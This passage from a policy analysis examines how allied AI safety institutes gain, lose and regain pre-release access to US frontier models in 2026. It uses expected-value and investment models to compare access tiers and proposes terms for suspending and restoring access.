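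Safety institutes also want access for a different purpose. Britain wanted atomic data to build weapons, and Turkey wanted jets for its air force. A safety institute wants to find and report a model's faults, which helps the supplier too. US officials may still worry if the model is very good at hacking, because the institute's government could also use it to attack or defend networks.

Of Britain's nuclear strategies, building its own weapon applies least well to frontier AI. A British bomb did the same job as an American one, and once Britain had it, the Americans had less to protect by withholding their secrets. A British frontier model might give ministers something to trade, but it would have to keep up with new American releases every few months, and the institute would still need to test the American models. For an institute, the nearest equivalent of the "substantial progress" that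 Congress required in 1958 is probably skill at testing, which it can develop on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

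## What rules should govern granting, suspending and restoring access?

Allied institutes could not have prevented the two withdrawals of 2026 by training their testers or securing their machines, since both withdrawals followed decisions in Washington. Few people dispute that the US government should have some say over who tests an unreleased American model. There is more disagreement about whether it should be able to stop a test at any time without giving a reason or a date for restoring access.

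### Why a home government wants control

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House's stated reason for getting new models first in September was to secure American systems before partners received them. That reason justifies delaying partners' access but not denying it, and the delay should last about as long as it takes to repair those systems.

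British figures give a rough idea of how long that might be. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan, the AI minister, said the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. If US agencies needed eight days, an ally could still get several weeks with a model due to launch in a month, but a 50-day wait would end after the launch. American hospitals and utilities may well be slower than British government departments, so a US official could reasonably ask for more than eight days.

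Giving more institutes access also raises the risk of leaks, because each one adds people and machines that a spy could target. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this concern legitimate and cites Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, who had British citizenship. According to a commentary from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, American export controls on chips had disappointed officials because China found other ways to train capable models, so controlling the models themselves was the next step. But the commentary also mentions reports that China had gained access to Mythos anyway. If those reports are right, shutting out allied testers did not keep the model from China, Washington's main worry.

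Developers also share unreleased models more readily if they trust everyone who will see them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel, notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Companies might share less with a home government that passed models or results on to foreign regulators. This is a stronger argument against sharing with the AI Office than with the UK institute, which cannot fine anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly welcomed the British tests, and it was the White House that reportedly asked them to hold models back.

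### The case against unpredictable withdrawal

On 2 July, two days after the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic, Chatham House argued that sudden reversals confuse markets and investors, and that tighter restrictions on a valuable technology never fully stop its spread. Restricting a model just before release also does nothing to slow development, because the developer has already built it. Excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared emergency, such as a global financial crash in which AI played a part.

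A supporter of the controls could reply that imperfect controls can still be useful. A restriction that delays a hostile government by four months gives defenders four more months to repair their systems. The reversals are also easier to justify if officials were learning. They had never dealt with a model like this before, and they lifted the ban once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. A fixed rule might have kept the ban in place longer.

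This is a fair defence of having controls and of changing them. It does not explain why officials gave no notice and published no criteria, and it barely answers the point about safety institutes, because keeping a model from a government laboratory in London probably delays a hostile state very little. But Chatham House's claim about the evidence base is hard to measure, because only one model is confirmed to have been released without the UK institute testing it first, and nobody knows what the institute would have found.

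In the RUSI commentary, Hurel accepts that governments have security reasons to control access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have. The EU's powers of access are at least set out in a public law, but the threshold that brings a model under the scheme in President Trump's June order is classified. Hurel also asks whether 30 days of early government access is the minimum a cyber review needs "or simply the period that proved negotiable". Her suspicion has some support, since Chatham House mentions reports that lobbying had reduced the period from 90 days.

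She expects the objection that standards bodies move too slowly, so she proposes working in phases. Governments and developers would first agree on a minimum level of disclosure, common terms for access, and published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes a partner "trusted". Formal standards would follow. She thinks a common standard would help developers too, because a company negotiating alone with the White House has little leverage, especially one the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk.

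The best reply to RUSI is that some criteria should stay secret. If the US government published its exact threshold, a hostile state would learn which abilities worry it, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Hurel partly concedes this, and wants classified arrangements to follow a common template where possible. For example, a government could publish who decides, how long a review may take and how to appeal, but keep the test scores secret.

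A standard also cannot bind a government that has not accepted it. In June Anthropic faced criminal penalties and shut its models down, and no industry agreement would have changed that. A standard might be more useful against an informal request like the one in September, because a company could cite it when asking for a reason and an end date.

### Who counts as a trusted partner?

Allied representatives and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for allies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, a few days after the ban on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that the allies raised the idea, while CEPA wrote that Lutnick pitched it to them. A diplomatic source quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. A safety institute might qualify automatically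 if Washington approved countries, but it would have to apply alongside banks and software firms if Washington approved organisations.

CEPA objects that Washington could grant or remove the status at will, so allies would compete for places on the list. American companies already face some of this uncertainty with the White House's own programme, as the title of The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* indicates.

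A government could also use access as leverage in negotiations on other matters. In July an EU delegation visited the United States to plan a dialogue on technology, which both sides expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. During the visit the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", Axios reported. His remark suggests he thought Washington might ask for changes to European law in return for access. If the security criteria for access were published, an ally could at least show that it had met them and that any further demand was not about security.

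### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies jointly pay for the computing clusters that train frontier models, which would give allies a stake in the models. He proposes sharing the cost because he expects it to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He bases the plan on the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers that reflect how much each ally pays. The tiers affect how much technology an ally receives, which contracts its companies can bid for, and when it gets the aircraft.

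In Belfield's proposed partnership, the US government would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. Allies could object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Either allies would use the finished model through a central interface, or a licensed body in each country would hold a copy of the weights.

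Belfield compares this plan with a purely private project and a purely American government one on seven properties. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to the government project on security and last on feasibility.

Belfield's proposal is about building models, and he does not say what rights a safety institute would have. It could appeal to an institute because the United States would have a reason to keep its allies content. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have companies essential to making advanced chips, and other allies have researchers or cheap electricity. If the United States excluded them, they could in theory put those resources into a project of their own. He calls that a second-best option and doubts that it would be fully credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

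Threatening to leave works only if leaving would hurt the remaining partner, and an institute that left a testing agreement would mostly hurt itself. A place in a tiered programme is not secure, as Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme showed. Belfield's low feasibility rating also looks right, since the leading developers were still training their models separately in 2026.

The United States and nine partners have since agreed on something much smaller. In a November 2026 declaration on protecting AI supply chains, they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA does not mention access for safety institutes. Five of the partners (Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore) belong to the international testing network, while India, Israel,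 Qatar and the United Arab Emirates do not. If Washington used the list of signatories to choose trusted testers, Qatar would qualify, but Canada, France and the EU would not.

### Choosing a tier

A government that has to decide how much access to allow could compare the tiers with a simple formula:

value = (chance of finding a missed flaw × loss avoided) − (added chance of a leak × harm)

The best tier is the one with the largest value. The numbers in this example are invented. Finding a flaw that everyone else missed avoids a loss of 200 units, and a leak does 500 units of harm. Full access includes the model's weights, which stay sealed under enclave access.

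| Tier | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full access | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 0.01 × 500 = 5 | 5 |
| Enclave access | 0.04 × 200 = 8 | 0.002 × 500 = 1 | 7 |

Enclave access ranks first here because it gives up a fifth of the benefit and avoids four-fifths of the expected harm. But fairly small changes to the inputs would reverse the ranking. Each row below changes only one input.

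| Input | Value in the example | Full access is better if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a missed flaw, full access | 5% | Above 6% |
| Chance of finding a missed flaw, enclave | 4% | Below 3% |
| Added chance of a leak, full access | 1% | Below 0.6% |
| Added chance of a leak, enclave | 0.2% | Above 0.6% |
| Loss avoided | 200 | Above 400 |
| Harm from a leak | 500 | Below 250 |

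Nobody can estimate these inputs accurately enough to be sure which side of the line they fall on. The UK institute has found flaws that developers' published tests missed, but developers rarely reveal which ones they would have found themselves. The loss avoided also depends on how the developer and others respond to the finding. It is zero if the developer releases the model unchanged and nobody else takes precautions.

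Leaks are so rare that a clean record proves little. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even if none of those assessments caused a leak, the true chance of one could still be almost 10% per assessment (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), ten times the figure in the example. It would take about 300 assessments without a leak to show that the chance is below 1%, and about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%, and the models and the security would have changed many times by then.

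Two governments can also disagree even if they accept the same probabilities. Suppose that 80 of the 200 units of avoided loss would have fallen on the United States, 60 on the ally and the rest elsewhere. A leak would cause a loss of 450 units for the United States and 50 for the ally. If each government counts only its own gains and losses, full access is worth −0.5 to the United States and 2.5 to the ally, while enclave access is worth 2.3 to each. The ally would ask for full access and the United States would refuse. Enclave access would be an obvious compromise, provided that the technology works for frontier models, which no one has yet shown.

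The formula also applies to the argument for patching American systems first. Once US agencies have repaired their networks, a leak does less damage. If the harm falls from 500 to 200, full access is worth 8 and enclave access 7.6, so the government could reasonably wait and then give the ally full access. But waiting leaves less time for testing, and if that halved the testers' chance of finding a missed flaw, full access would be worth only 3. The government would then have done better to allow enclave access from the first day.

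### How revocable access affects investment

An institute has to hire testers and build tools before it can use a model well. It may decide not to do either if it expects to lose access soon.

Suppose that building a team costs 12 units, each month of access yields 1 unit, and the institute has a probability r of permanently losing access each month. Access lasts 1/r months on average, so the team is worth building only if r is below 1/12, or about 8% a month. At 5% a month, the institute can expect 20 months of access and a net gain of 8 units, while at 10% it can expect 10 months and a net loss of 2.

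An institute with an 8% risk of losing access each month would have only about a 35% chance of keeping access for a full year. The two interruptions in 2026 are weak evidence of the real risk, because access was restored both times.

Temporary suspensions do less harm than this, though more than their length suggests. If an institute gets its 12 units of value a year from four pre-release tests worth 3 units each, it loses a quarter of the year's value when a suspension prevents one test, even if the suspension lasts only 17 days, or about 5% of the year.

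Better terms can make the investment worthwhile even if the risk of losing access remains. If a home government promised six months' notice before ending access, the institute could expect 1/r + 6 months of access, where r is the monthly chance that the government decides to end it. The break-even risk would then double to about 17% a month. The government could still end access, but only after giving notice.

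An institute can also protect itself by building things it can use elsewhere. If it could recover 4 of the 12 units by moving the team to other work, the break-even risk would rise to 12.5%. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recommend something similar for the UK institute, which they say can no longer take early access for granted. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow, partly through Inspect, its open-source evaluation software, which other national institutes already use. It could also do more research on how to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

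This would make the institute less vulnerable, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that supporting the testing industry would need a wider mandate from ministers and that the institute could overstretch its technical staff. If it moved many of its best people to other projects, it would also find fewer flaws in the models it did get, which would weaken its case for early access.

### Possible terms for an agreement

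The published agreements contain no procedure for suspending or restoring access, so most of the rules below are illustrations. The rules from Hurel and colleagues come from RUSI's framework for private evaluators and would need adapting for a government institute.

| Term | Possible rule | Who gains | What could go wrong | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | Before access starts, the institute passes a security assessment and vets its testers. The criteria are public. | Developers, and institutes that prepare well | Only rich allies can afford to qualify | Assessment and vetting from Hurel and colleagues; published criteria from RUSI |
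| Triggers | A published list, such as a stolen credential or a breach of the test plan. An unwelcome finding is never a trigger. | The institute | A vague list restrains nobody, and a narrow one omits the next emergency | Illustration |
| Notice | 30 days, except in an emergency | The institute, which can finish its tests | A disloyal tester has time to copy files | Illustration |
| Emergency suspension | Immediate, but it lapses after 14 days. Officials may renew it once, with written reasons. | The home government can act quickly, and the institute gets an end date | Officials start a new suspension when the old one lapses | Illustration |
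| Who decides | One named official, after consulting the ally and the developer | Allies get a hearing, and everyone knows whom to ask | The consultation is a formality | Consultation adapted from Belfield; named official is an illustration |
| Review | A panel from both governments gives its opinion within ten days | The institute and the developer | The panel splits along national lines or cannot see classified evidence | Need for recourse from RUSI; panel is an illustration |
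| Unfinished tests | The institute reports dangerous abilities within a set number of hours, then seals its transcripts | The developer and the public | Sealed copies could still leak | Reporting deadline from Hurel and colleagues; sealing is an illustration |
| Return | When the suspension lapses, the institute gets the same tier back, plus the days it lost | The institute | The developer has to delay a launch or break the promise | Illustration |

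Some of these terms conflict. Hurel and colleagues propose that contracts require evaluators to destroy a developer's data, but an institute that deletes its transcripts during a suspension can't defend its findings in a review. An agreement would have to postpone deletion until the review is over.

The time limit on emergency suspensions would probably have made the most difference in 2026. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and 17 days passed between the first report of the White House's September request and the report of its reversal. Under a 14-day limit, officials would have had to give written reasons or restore access both times. But two consecutive 14-day suspensions would still outlast most pre-release tests, so the institute would also need the promise of extra testing days.

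Without agreed terms for restoring access, institutes must rely on lobbying to regain it. In his October speech, Narayan said a recent meeting between King Charles III, ministers and AI executives had helped secure the policy change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. An institute in Nairobi or Ottawa would be unlikely to get similar help.

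A developer could also promise an allied institute that it would challenge an order to cut off testing. Hurel points out that Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Such a promise would have been relevant to the export controls in June, which Anthropic never contested in court, but of little use in September, when there seems to have been no order to challenge.

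### Pressure to soften findings

An institute has a reason to avoid offending whoever can revoke its access, even if nobody threatens it. Suppose the institute in the investment example faces a 2% monthly risk of permanently losing access, and a harsh report would raise that risk to 4%. Its expected remaining access would fall from 50 months to 25, so it would lose 25 units, about twice what it spent on building the team.

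There is no public evidence that the UK institute has softened a finding. It published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra even though it depended on OpenAI for early access. But softening would be hard to detect from outside, since the institute might do it by wording a summary more mildly or by not running a test.

An institute that has to show it finds what others miss could also err in the other direction, by making a minor flaw sound serious. That would displease the developer and, in time, the governments that rely on its reports.

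A ban on suspending access because of an institute's findings would help only a little, because officials who disliked a report could cite security instead. They would find it harder to hide the connection if the institute sent each report to its own parliament on a fixed date, whether or not it had access at the time, and if they had to give written reasons for any suspension. A poorly explained suspension the week after a critical report would then at least look suspicious. It might also help to prevent the staff who negotiate access from editing the findings, though in a small institute the same director would usually be responsible for both.
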